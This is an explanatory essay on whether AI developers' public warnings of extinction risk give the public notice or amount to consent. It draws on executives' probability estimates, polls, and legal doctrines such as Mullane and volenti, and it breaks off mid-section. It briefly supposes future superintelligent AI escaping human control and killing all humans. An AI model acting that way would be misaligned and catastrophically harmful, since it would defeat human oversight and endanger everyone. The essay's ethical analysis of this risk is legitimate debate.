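# Whether public warning of AI extinction risk gives the public notice, consent or neither

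## The warnings, and the argument that they settle the matter

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all human beings. Researchers disagree widely about how large that chance is, and some think it is very small. Unlike their counterparts in most hazardous industries, leaders of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have told the public that their own technology could end in catastrophe for everyone. They have said so at conferences, on podcasts and before the United States Senate, while continuing to build the technology.

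Warnings ordinarily change what people can fairly complain about. A swimmer who reads a sign about a strong current and goes in anyway has less of a complaint against the town than one who had no sign. Someone might similarly argue that because the AI companies warned everyone, nobody can object later. That argument has some force, but it treats three questions as one: whether people knew of the danger, whether they agreed to face it, and whether anyone had the right to expose them to it.

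### What company leaders said

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of Inflection AI and Stability AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders of Meta had not signed.

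The sentence includes no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no mention of who creates the risk. A reader could think AI was an outside threat, like a new virus. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day the statement was released, objected that AI is not a tsunami and asked why people who fear it so gravely keep releasing and improving it. The May statement did not ask any company to stop anything, whereas an open letter signed two months earlier by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.

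Altman had used blunter language for years. *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, collects some of it. At a conference in 2015 he said, perhaps as a joke, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he described the bad case on a podcast as "lights out for all of us". The same year, he told a Senate subcommittee only that if the technology goes wrong, it can go "quite wrong". A podcast listener and a senator could have come away with very different ideas of what he feared.

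### Probabilities, and what they are probabilities of

Insiders usually express the danger as p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. People use the term for different events, so a figure means little unless readers know which one the speaker means. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

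Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said of AI at a seminar in 2024 that "there's some chance that it will end humanity" and put that chance at about 10% or 20%. The News reported that he thought the good scenario outweighed the bad one but did not explain how he had reached that view. Fortune's *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* (2024) reports that by October of that year, when he was raising money for xAI, he was giving the same odds of AI going bad, a vaguer outcome than the end of humanity.

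Amodei's 25% figure is better known than the words he attached to it. On 17 September 2025, at a summit in Washington, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him for his p(doom), the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so either the 25% includes much besides extinction or he was speaking loosely. Taken literally, his answer makes 25% an upper bound on his estimate of extinction. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already reported 10% to 25% as his odds of AI wiping out humanity. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of "real danger", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) interpreted as civilisation-level damage unless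 people intervene quickly and well. Many people could survive damage on that scale, so this warning also covers outcomes short of extinction.

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, about the chance that AI destroys human civilisation, and offered his own guess of about 10%. Pichai gave no number. He said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because the danger partly corrects itself. If the risk is high, he argued, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent the disaster (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2023 statement, said only "It's not zero" when interviewed in August 2026. She told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that anything more would be guessing.

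Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to voice his concerns, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, also calls all the estimates wild guesses, and he thinks the outcome is far less likely than nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the risk at 99.99%. By the summer of 2026, an attentive member of the public could have learned from these statements that many of the people building AI took the danger seriously, but not how large the danger was, because the speakers did not know.

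### What the speakers wanted from their listeners

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the center released the 2023 statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*. Alongside the statement, the center published a narrower aim. It said that people found it hard to voice worries about the gravest risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared those worries. People have common knowledge of something when each of them knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher with that knowledge can speak up without expecting to look eccentric.

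People inside the companies gave their own reasons for the warnings. Altman told senators that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about the danger and to work with government to prevent it. Ibrahim said it would be irresponsible of her and her colleagues not to talk about existential risk. Amodei thinks candour about the dangers is key to a good outcome. Hinton, who speaks for no company, wants to "wake people up" so that they press politicians to act, as Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* reported. Critics suspected other motives. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, responded to the 2023 statement by charging that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

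None of these speakers claimed to have obtained anyone's agreement by warning them. Hendrycks's remark that people deserve to know the stakes suggests the opposite, since people are usually owed information because they still have something to decide or demand. Hinton's purpose depends on their still having a say, because he is warning them in the hope that they will object.

### Four terms and three questions

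A person or company **imposes a risk** on other people by exposing them to a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians even when nobody gets hurt.

The extinction risk that AI developers add is hard to estimate. If humanity's chance of extinction over some period is *q* without advanced AI and *r* with it, the net addition is *r* − *q*. Fridman suggested to Pichai, who agreed, that AI might save humanity from its other dangers, in which case the difference could be small or even negative. A developer might add that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so its own share is smaller still. Both arguments concern the net harm of building advanced AI and may help to justify building it, but neither shows that anyone agreed to it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient acts without consent even if the operation improves the patient's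 odds.

**Notice** is information about a danger or decision that reaches the people it affects, or that others may fairly treat them as having received. For example, a tenant has had notice of what a properly delivered letter says even if she never opens it.

**Consent** is a person's own voluntary act of permitting what would otherwise wrong them. Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, told Dazed that it has to be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". A warning can help make consent informed, but it doesn't by itself make an agreement free or revocable, or bring one about. A person can also consent tacitly, by silence or by staying, in a setting where people understand either as agreement. Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they have given it.

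**Legitimacy** is the standing to take a decision that other people will have to live with. A stranger who repaints your house without your permission lacks that standing, even if the new colour is better. Where a decision affects a whole population, one possible source of legitimacy is collective authorisation, which is permission given for everyone through a fair political procedure and binding on those who disagreed.

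The moral effect of the AI warnings depends on whether the companies told people about the risk, whether people agreed to it, and whether building the technology is permissible anyway. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger acts rightly, though she has neither told him nor obtained his agreement. A neighbour who announces that he will burn tyres upwind of your bedroom has told you about it without getting your agreement. Two duellists know the danger and agree to it, but many people would still say that each does wrong in shooting at the other.

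### The argument in five steps

Anyone who moves from "you were told" to "you cannot complain" needs something like the following.

1. The builders of advanced AI announced publicly that it might cause human extinction.
2. People therefore know of the danger.
3. Knowing of it, they carried on with their lives, and many of them use the products.
4. To carry on in the knowledge of a danger is to accept it.
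5. Whoever accepts a risk cannot complain of it.

If all five hold, the public has no complaint against the developers. The first claim is documented, although Altman, Pichai and Ibrahim gave no figure for the danger and Amodei's figure covered more than extinction. The evidence is mixed on whether people therefore know of the danger. In its 2023 release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. But in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. People can also know that there is a danger without knowing why. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told Vincent in 2023 that he was shocked that the public did not know how little the builders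 understood their own systems.

The claim that carrying on amounts to acceptance is different, because it concerns what people's behaviour means. Most people who heard the warnings went to work the next day, but they would have done so even if they had wholly refused to accept the risk. The final principle, that someone who accepts a risk can't complain about it, is a moral one, and at most it binds the person who accepted. Musk comes close to being such a person. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Even if this counts as consent, it covers only his own death.

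Hardly anyone defends all five steps in public. None of Altman, Amodei, Pichai or Ibrahim does so in these remarks. Musk's view that the good scenario outweighs the bad belongs to a rival argument, that building AI is permissible because of what it will probably bring, regardless of what the public has accepted. One part of the five-step argument does circulate, namely the claim that people who use chatbots thereby agree to what the companies are doing. Critics of the companies have raised it as an objection, attributed it to unnamed others, and answered it.

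Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* charges that OpenAI and Anthropic released AI on the world "without our permission or consent" while predicting grave harm from it, and that the prediction makes their conduct worse. This argument has some merit. A warning informs the public, but it also shows that the speaker knew of the danger, so anyone who brought a complaint could use the warning as evidence, even if it was supposed to answer that complaint.

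## What counts as notice, and whether the AI warnings gave it

Anyone who says "you were told" has to show that people know of the danger, or at least that it is fair to treat them as if they do. Most of the world's eight billion people never heard Altman on a podcast or read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The argument can still succeed if publicity is enough to put everyone on notice, and courts have long had to decide when publicity is enough.

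### Actual and constructive notice

A person has actual notice when the information reaches her. She has constructive notice when the law treats her as informed, whether or not she is, because someone took proper steps to tell her or because she could have found out with ordinary care. In many countries, for example, a house buyer must honour a mortgage recorded in the public land register, even if she never looked there.

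Constructive notice prevents people from escaping their obligations by leaving letters unopened. But it also allows a sender to bind people who know nothing about the matter, so courts insist that the sender make a real effort to inform them.

### Why notice matters: the chance to object

The standard American test for notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a case about a newspaper advertisement. New York allowed trust companies, which manage money for beneficiaries, to pool many small trusts into one fund. Central Hanover set up such a fund in 1946 and asked a court the next year to approve its first accounts, which covered 113 trusts and nearly $3 million. Approval of the accounts would end every claim a beneficiary might have against the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period they covered.

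The bank announced the court case in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks, which was all that state law required. The advertisement named the bank, the fund and the trusts, but not the people whose money was at stake. Kenneth Mullane, whom the court had appointed to represent everyone with an interest in the fund's income, objected that this notice was inadequate.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, largely agreed. Notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case, and must give them a chance to object. The sender has to use a method that someone who wanted to inform the absent person might choose, and anything less is a "mere gesture". Jackson observed that even a local resident would see a notice in small type in the back pages of a newspaper only by chance.

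The court let the bank rely on the newspaper for beneficiaries it could not trace with reasonable effort, because nothing else was likely to work much better. But the bank had the addresses of other beneficiaries on its books and regularly sent them money, so it had to write to them. The court did not require every letter to arrive, because all the beneficiaries had the same interest in honest management. If most of them heard about the case and one objected successfully, they would all benefit.

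Later decisions also criticized weak methods of notice. In a 1953 railroad bankruptcy case, the U.S. Supreme Court called newspaper notice "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for delivering the papers. In 1982 the court applied the same test to eviction notices that Kentucky officials had posted on tenants' doors. The officials knew that children sometimes tore the notices down, and the court held that posting them was not enough.

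Jackson also explained that notice matters because due process requires above all that people have an opportunity to be heard. That right is worth little to someone who does not know that a case is under way and so cannot choose whether to "acquiesce or contest". Notice is therefore a means to a hearing. Only a judge's decree, made after a hearing at which the beneficiaries could have objected, would end their claims, so an advertisement without a hearing would not have ended them.

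This constitutional rule governs courts and public authorities, so a company that talks about extinction at a conference does not break it. The reasoning is still relevant because anyone who makes the five-step argument is, like the bank, trying to cut off other people's complaints by pointing to an announcement.

### Informing people and asking them

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats informing people and obtaining their consent as separate duties. An organisation that uses personal data must tell people who it is, why it wants the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. This duty applies whether the organisation collects the data from the person directly (Article 13) or gets it elsewhere (Article 14), and whether or not it needs anyone's consent.

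The organisation also needs a lawful ground for using the data. Article 6 lists six, including consent and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person agreed, and must let her withdraw as easily as she agreed. Recital 42, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, adds that consent is not free if the person cannot refuse without suffering for it. Recital 43 rules out consent as a ground where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, as there often is between a citizen and a public authority.

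Suppose a shop installs a camera above its entrance and puts up a sign saying that it is filming. A customer who reads the sign and walks in has had notice. That alone does not mean she has consented, but the shop does not usually need her consent, because its interest in preventing theft normally justifies the camera. That interest would not justify a camera in the changing rooms, even if the shop put up a sign there too.

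A developer that warns the public about the risk of extinction from AI has told people something they are entitled to know, but it still needs a justification for exposing them to that risk.

### Four tests of a public warning

A public warning can fail as notice in four ways. It may not reach the people in danger, although the speaker had better ways to reach them. It may leave out what they need to know to understand their situation. The speaker may give them good reason not to believe it. Or it may come after the decision is closed, when nobody is still willing or able to hear their objections.

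Three of these come directly from Jackson's opinion, which required notice to convey the necessary information and leave people reasonable time to respond. Credibility is implicit in his rejection of notice given as a mere gesture, since a sender who really wanted to inform people would not deliver the message in a way that encouraged them to ignore it.

### Reach

The broadest surveys have asked about awareness of AI itself rather than about warnings of extinction. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. The median across countries was 34% for "a lot", 47% for "a little" and 14% for "nothing at all". These figures limit how many people can have had actual notice, because someone who has heard nothing about AI cannot have heard that it might kill everyone. Someone who has heard a little may not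 have heard the warnings either.

Awareness also varied widely. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47% in the United States and 12% in Kenya. India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half had heard even a little. A median counts each country once, so it gives little weight to India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. Within countries, older and less educated people had generally heard less. In Poland, 68% of people who were online almost constantly had heard a lot, compared with 26% of those online less often. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people least likely to have heard about AI.

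Many Americans believed in the danger long before the autumn of 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause humanity's extinction (reported in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (reported in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

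But people can believe in the danger without having had notice from those who create it. YouGov published its 43% figure in April 2023, a month before the Center for AI Safety released its statement. The poll behind the 61% figure also came before the statement, and the Center cited it in its release. TheWrap traces the idea to the 1991 film *Terminator 2*. Someone who fears AI because of a film may not know that the people who sell her a chatbot fear it too.

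The companies could argue that they did what was practicable. They cannot contact most people on Earth individually, so press coverage may be the best available method, as the newspaper was for the beneficiaries the bank could not trace. Article 14 of the GDPR similarly lets an organisation publish information instead of contacting each person if individual contact would take disproportionate effort. The companies could also rely on the court's point about shared interests. Everyone has the same interest in not dying, so if enough senators, journalists and campaigners hear the warning, they can object on behalf of the rest.

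This defence is reasonable for strangers but weak for customers. Like the bank, the companies are in regular contact with many of the people they would need to inform. OpenAI has long displayed a line beneath ChatGPT's text box telling users that the system can make mistakes, so it can put a notice where users will see it. Company leaders gave their extinction warnings elsewhere, so a customer might use the product every day without seeing them.

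### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He said they carried on because many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

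Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. TheWrap reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence that would arise when AI systems improve themselves.

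A third researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios described the reaction as an online panic among people who had just discovered a debate researchers considered routine, and noted that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given similar figures before.

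If millions of people were shocked in 2026 to learn what Altman had been saying since 2015, the earlier warnings had apparently not reached them.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because one person can view a post several times and Axios gave no survey showing how many readers learned something new. The YouGov poll suggests that a year earlier, about half of American adults already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. People can also react strongly to something they half knew, as a smoker who has seen the warning on every packet for twenty years may still be shaken when a doctor shows him an X-ray.

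The most plausible explanation is that many people had heard, perhaps from films or headlines, that AI might destroy humanity, but did not know that people inside the companies put the odds at one in ten, or that Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This remains an inference, because nobody appears to have polled the public before and after Coxon's post on whether they knew what developers believed. If it is right, the earlier warnings gave many people notice of a possible danger but not of the developers' own assessment of it.

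Polls after the episode found widespread concern. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Public First also asked the same question of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results. In Russia, Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November about the milder fear that AI could escape human control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18% called this fear definitely justified and 41% probably justified.

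All of these pollsters asked people what they believed, not what they had been told. Reuters and Ipsos came closer to measuring notice in a four-day poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But a person could follow that story without learning that anyone feared extinction. Nearly a third of respondents did not say they had followed it, even though the subject was hard to avoid that month.

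Under Jackson's test, notice is adequate if the sender chose a sensible method at the time, even if some people miss the message. The 2023 statements therefore don't fail the test just because many people missed them. The Kentucky evictions are a better guide to what happened next, because they show that a sender who learns its notices are not getting through can no longer claim the method is adequate. Since September 2026, the developers have had reason to think that many people missed their warnings.

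### Content

A hazard notice normally states the danger, what it can do and how to avoid it. A sign at a chemical plant might read "Chlorine gas. Can kill. Keep out." The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement does some of this, but it recommends a priority for governments and includes little information for the person in danger. Hubinger's posts are closer to the usual form.

| What a reader would need to know | Statement of May 2023 | Hubinger's posts, September 2026 |
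|---|---|---|
| What could happen | Extinction | The death of all humans |
| How likely it is | No estimate | More than 10% within a decade, in his personal view |
| What would cause it | "AI" | Superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, not present models |
| Who is creating the danger | Nobody named | AI developers, including his own employer |
| Whether anyone can control it | No information | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
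| What the reader should do | Nothing for individuals | Nothing for individuals |

The signatories of the 2023 statement might answer that they had no probability to give. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article that argues for regulation, accepts that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause extinction. It adds that most of the experts who raise the alarm say nobody can dismiss the risk because its probability is unclear, not that the probability is high.

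This excuses the missing number but not the other gaps. A company can honestly say that it does not know how likely the danger is, that its staff disagree, that it has no reliable way to control the systems it hopes to build, and that it intends to continue because it expects rivals to build them anyway. The public would have learned something important from each of these statements. Hubinger and Coxon together made most of them in a few paragraphs, which suggests that length and technical complexity were not the obstacle.

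TechCentral.ie reports a more serious allegation from Coxon, that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. He said he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the official warnings understated what the speakers believed, as if the chemical plant had replaced "can kill" with "may cause discomfort". Coxon is one former employee, though, and he did not name the executives. Marks's remark about senior staff is consistent with the allegation, but it is a colleague's impression rather than a count.

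One counterargument is that a short, vague statement is sometimes better notice. Hundreds of people who disagreed about timing, mechanism and probability could all sign the 2023 sentence, and their agreement was informative. A detailed text would have attracted fewer names and perhaps fewer readers. This is a good defence of the statement as an alarm. But an alarm prompts people to find out more, and those who then looked for details in what the companies' leaders had said would have found probabilities of different events, some jokes and several refusals to guess.

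### Credibility

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, which may attract investors. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and insisted the warning was not a marketing stunt.

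A person can have notice of something she does not believe. If a tenant throws away a genuine letter from her landlord because she thinks it is a scam, she has still had notice. She has not had notice if the landlord had already sent her a dozen fake prize draws on the same notepaper, because he gave her a reason to ignore him. Disbelief therefore defeats notice only when the speaker's own conduct has made the warning hard to believe. President Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax" does not count against the developers, who did not ask for it, but their own fundraising and promotion do. So does their continuing to build what they say may kill everyone, since many people reasonably infer that someone who believed this would stop.

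Another explanation, from Coxon's account of the race, is that the developers are sincere but expect someone worse to build the technology if they do not. That would make sense of a frightened company that keeps going, but a listener who has not heard this explanation may take the company's behaviour as proof that the fear is false. The speakers therefore had a reason to accompany each warning with an explanation of why they were continuing, but the 2023 statement included none.

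Reassurance raises a similar problem. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic responded to the September posts by stressing that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That may well be true, but it compares Anthropic with its competitors and does not address Hubinger's point that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone who heard both the warning and the reassurance could easily conclude that the problem was under control. Hubinger's own remark that present models pose little risk, however, makes the warning more exact by placing the danger in the systems the companies intend to build next.

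Experiments suggest that people do not simply discount such warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about different dangers.

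Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against Emily Bender's claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. In all three experiments, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi showed the headlines to people who had agreed to take a survey, so their results do not show how many people would notice a warning in ordinary life or remember it a month later. A participant could also become more worried without learning who was creating the risk or why. Still, the headlines had an effect, which they should not have had if people regarded every such message as hype.

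Polls from late 2026 fit the experimental finding that extinction is not people's greatest worry. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two extinction figures probably differ largely because of wording, since a person can be concerned about a risk without rating it as high. Neither figure suggests that the public fully believes the warnings or entirely dismisses them.

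### Whether there is any danger to give notice of

Sceptics reject the question of whether the warnings gave notice, because notice informs people of a danger and, in their view, nobody has established that there is one. Engineers base flood warnings on records of past floods, and doctors learn about side effects from trials. AI has caused no past extinctions to study, and nobody has a tested theory of how superintelligence would behave. LeCun calls all estimates of the risk wild guesses. Sceptics think that calling the warnings "notice" presents a guess as a finding, and that people who accept it as one may give up plans, careers or having children because of something that was never going to happen.

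The sceptics are right that the probability is unknown, and even Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no consensus. But people often receive notice of dangers that nobody has established. Doctors who run the first trial of a new drug tell volunteers that it may have unforeseen effects, and they would be wrong to withhold that warning just because no such effect had yet appeared. If some of those doctors privately feared that the drug was lethal, the volunteers would want to know that too, even if other experts thought the fear absurd. Similarly, the public can have notice that senior people at frontier developers fear extinction, whether or not they are right to. A fair notice would add that other experts think the fear misplaced.

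The sceptical view also does not support the claim that the public has accepted the risk. If there is no danger, people cannot have been given notice of it or have accepted it. A developer therefore cannot consistently tell critics both that it warned them and that the danger does not exist.

### A decision still open

The bank had also written to the beneficiaries it knew of when each trust first joined the fund, enclosing the parts of the law that dealt with future accounts. The U.S. Supreme Court found this insufficient because people could not learn from a copy of a statute, sent months or perhaps years ahead, that a particular case was now under way. The 2023 statement has the same weakness. Someone who read it could learn that AI might cause extinction, but not that a company was about to train a particular system, when it would do so, or to whom she could object.

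The warnings were timely in one respect. If Hubinger is right that present models carry little risk, the most important decisions are still to come. Lawmakers have begun to consider them. In the week before Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence and to pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator sets safety rules. TheWrap reports that Representative Ted Lieu has proposed a separate bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. A voter who heard the warnings in September could write to her representative and vote in the midterm elections due on 3 November.

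That is less than the beneficiaries had. American courts require a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner" (quoted in Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*). The beneficiaries could appear before a judge who had to consider their objections before ruling and could rule in their favour. No frontier developer has to consider the public's objections before it trains a more capable model, and no official has to do so on the public's behalf. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders told a forum in Washington in September that the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. He was arguing for his own bill, but he was right about this. Trump, meanwhile, said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves.

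A defender of the companies might reply that elections and legislatures give the public its hearing, and that no other kind is practical for a whole population. This reply has some force in the United States, where Congress could stop a training run. It has much less in Kenya or India, whose citizens face the same danger but cannot vote for Congress.

The difference affects what anyone can infer from silence. A beneficiary who threw away a proper letter from the bank would have lost her claims, because she had passed up a chance to put her case to a judge. A person who read Hubinger's post in September 2026 and went back to work had no comparable chance.

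## Why knowing of a risk is not accepting it: volenti and assumption of risk

Suppose someone has read every warning, believes them all and goes to work the next day. According to the five-step argument, she has accepted the risk, because anyone who knows of a danger and carries on accepts it. Defendants in accident cases have made this claim for well over a century, usually about a worker or passenger who knew of the danger that later hurt them. Their defence is called *volenti non fit injuria* (volenti for short), a Latin maxim meaning that no legal wrong is done to a willing person. American lawyers call it assumption of risk.

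### What a defendant has to prove

Volenti is a complete defence: if it succeeds, a defendant who carelessly injured someone pays nothing. Courts therefore demand a lot before they accept it. CLIC's *Voluntary assumption of risk*, a public guide to the law of Hong Kong, which inherited the English rules, lists three things that the defendant must show:

1. The injured person fully knew the nature and extent of the risk.
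2. She accepted it voluntarily.
3. She agreed to release the defendant from legal responsibility.

The test of knowledge is subjective. The injured person must herself have appreciated the particular risk that hurt her, and it isn't enough that a sensible person would have noticed it. This is stricter than constructive notice, which can require a house buyer to honour a mortgage she never looked up.

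Acceptance is not voluntary if the person had no real freedom of choice, and CLIC adds that the defence is unlikely to succeed if she was under social, practical or economic pressure. The defence also requires a release, because people can accept the ordinary risks of an activity without excusing other people's carelessness. A skier, for example, accepts that she may fall on ice but has not agreed that the lift company may neglect its cables.

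A person can also fail to take reasonable care of themselves without having agreed to the risk. Lawyers call this failure contributory negligence, and since 1945 English courts have been able to reduce damages for it instead of refusing them.

People can accept a risk expressly, for example by signing a form before a motor race, or impliedly, when a court infers acceptance from what they did. The public has not expressly accepted the risk of extinction from AI, so the five-step argument depends on implied acceptance.

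Consenting to an act is different from accepting a chance of harm. A patient who agrees to surgery permits the surgeon to cut her, and both know the cut will happen. A passenger who gets into a car with a bad driver has not permitted a crash, though she may have accepted the chance of one. *Rethinking Risk-taking: The Death of Volenti* (2022), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, makes the point with a real case in which a man went flying with a drunk friend. If the pilot had asked "may I injure you by crashing the aircraft?", the passenger would probably have refused. Almost anyone would also refuse extinction, so a claim that the public has accepted something can only be about the chance of it.

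### The man under the crane

In the late nineteenth century, a labourer named Smith held a drill in position while two other men took turns hitting it with a hammer. Nearby, other workers loaded stones onto a steam crane, which swung them over his head. Smith knew this was dangerous and had complained about it, but he kept working. A stone fell from the crane and hit him on the head.

Smith sued his employers and won before a jury. The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict because it thought he had willingly accepted the risk. In *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed and restored his damages.

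Until then, workers in his position usually lost. Payne (1957) explained in *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* that judges had treated a worker who knowingly faced a danger without complaint as having consented to it as a matter of law. They did so even though they could see the difference between knowing of a danger and agreeing to it. Lord Justice Bowen had insisted on that difference in 1887, in a case that the injured worker still lost.

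Lord Watson, one of the judges who decided for Smith, said such cases usually raise the question of whether the worker had agreed that he, rather than his employer, would bear the loss if he got hurt. A man can rashly put himself in danger without agreeing to that. Nobody can take on a risk he doesn't know about, but Watson would not accept that a worker who knows of a danger and carries on has always agreed to bear it. Whether he has depends on the nature of the risk, the worker's connection with it and the other circumstances.

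Continuing to work does not show that a man accepts the danger, because a man who hates it but needs his wages will also keep drilling. Smith's complaint was evidence that he was in that position. In another case of the period, Justice Hawkins said of a worker who had faced a known danger that "his poverty, not his will" had accepted it.

Lord Herschell agreed with Watson and emphasised the source of the danger. A man who takes a job drilling rock may fairly bear the hazards of drilling itself. But the stones overhead were dangerous because of the employer's negligence, and Herschell did not think an employer could escape liability for a risk it had negligently created just because the worker stayed.

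Watson said only that staying in a job does not "in every case" imply acceptance of the risk, so the decision leaves open that it sometimes does. According to Payne, the courts did not say clearly until 1944 that workers accept only the risks that ordinarily go with their jobs.

### The drunk driver and the drunk pilot

A worker who leaves a dangerous job may go hungry, while a passenger who refuses a lift usually has less to lose. A court therefore has more reason to treat the passenger's decision to ride as acceptance of the risk than the worker's decision to stay.

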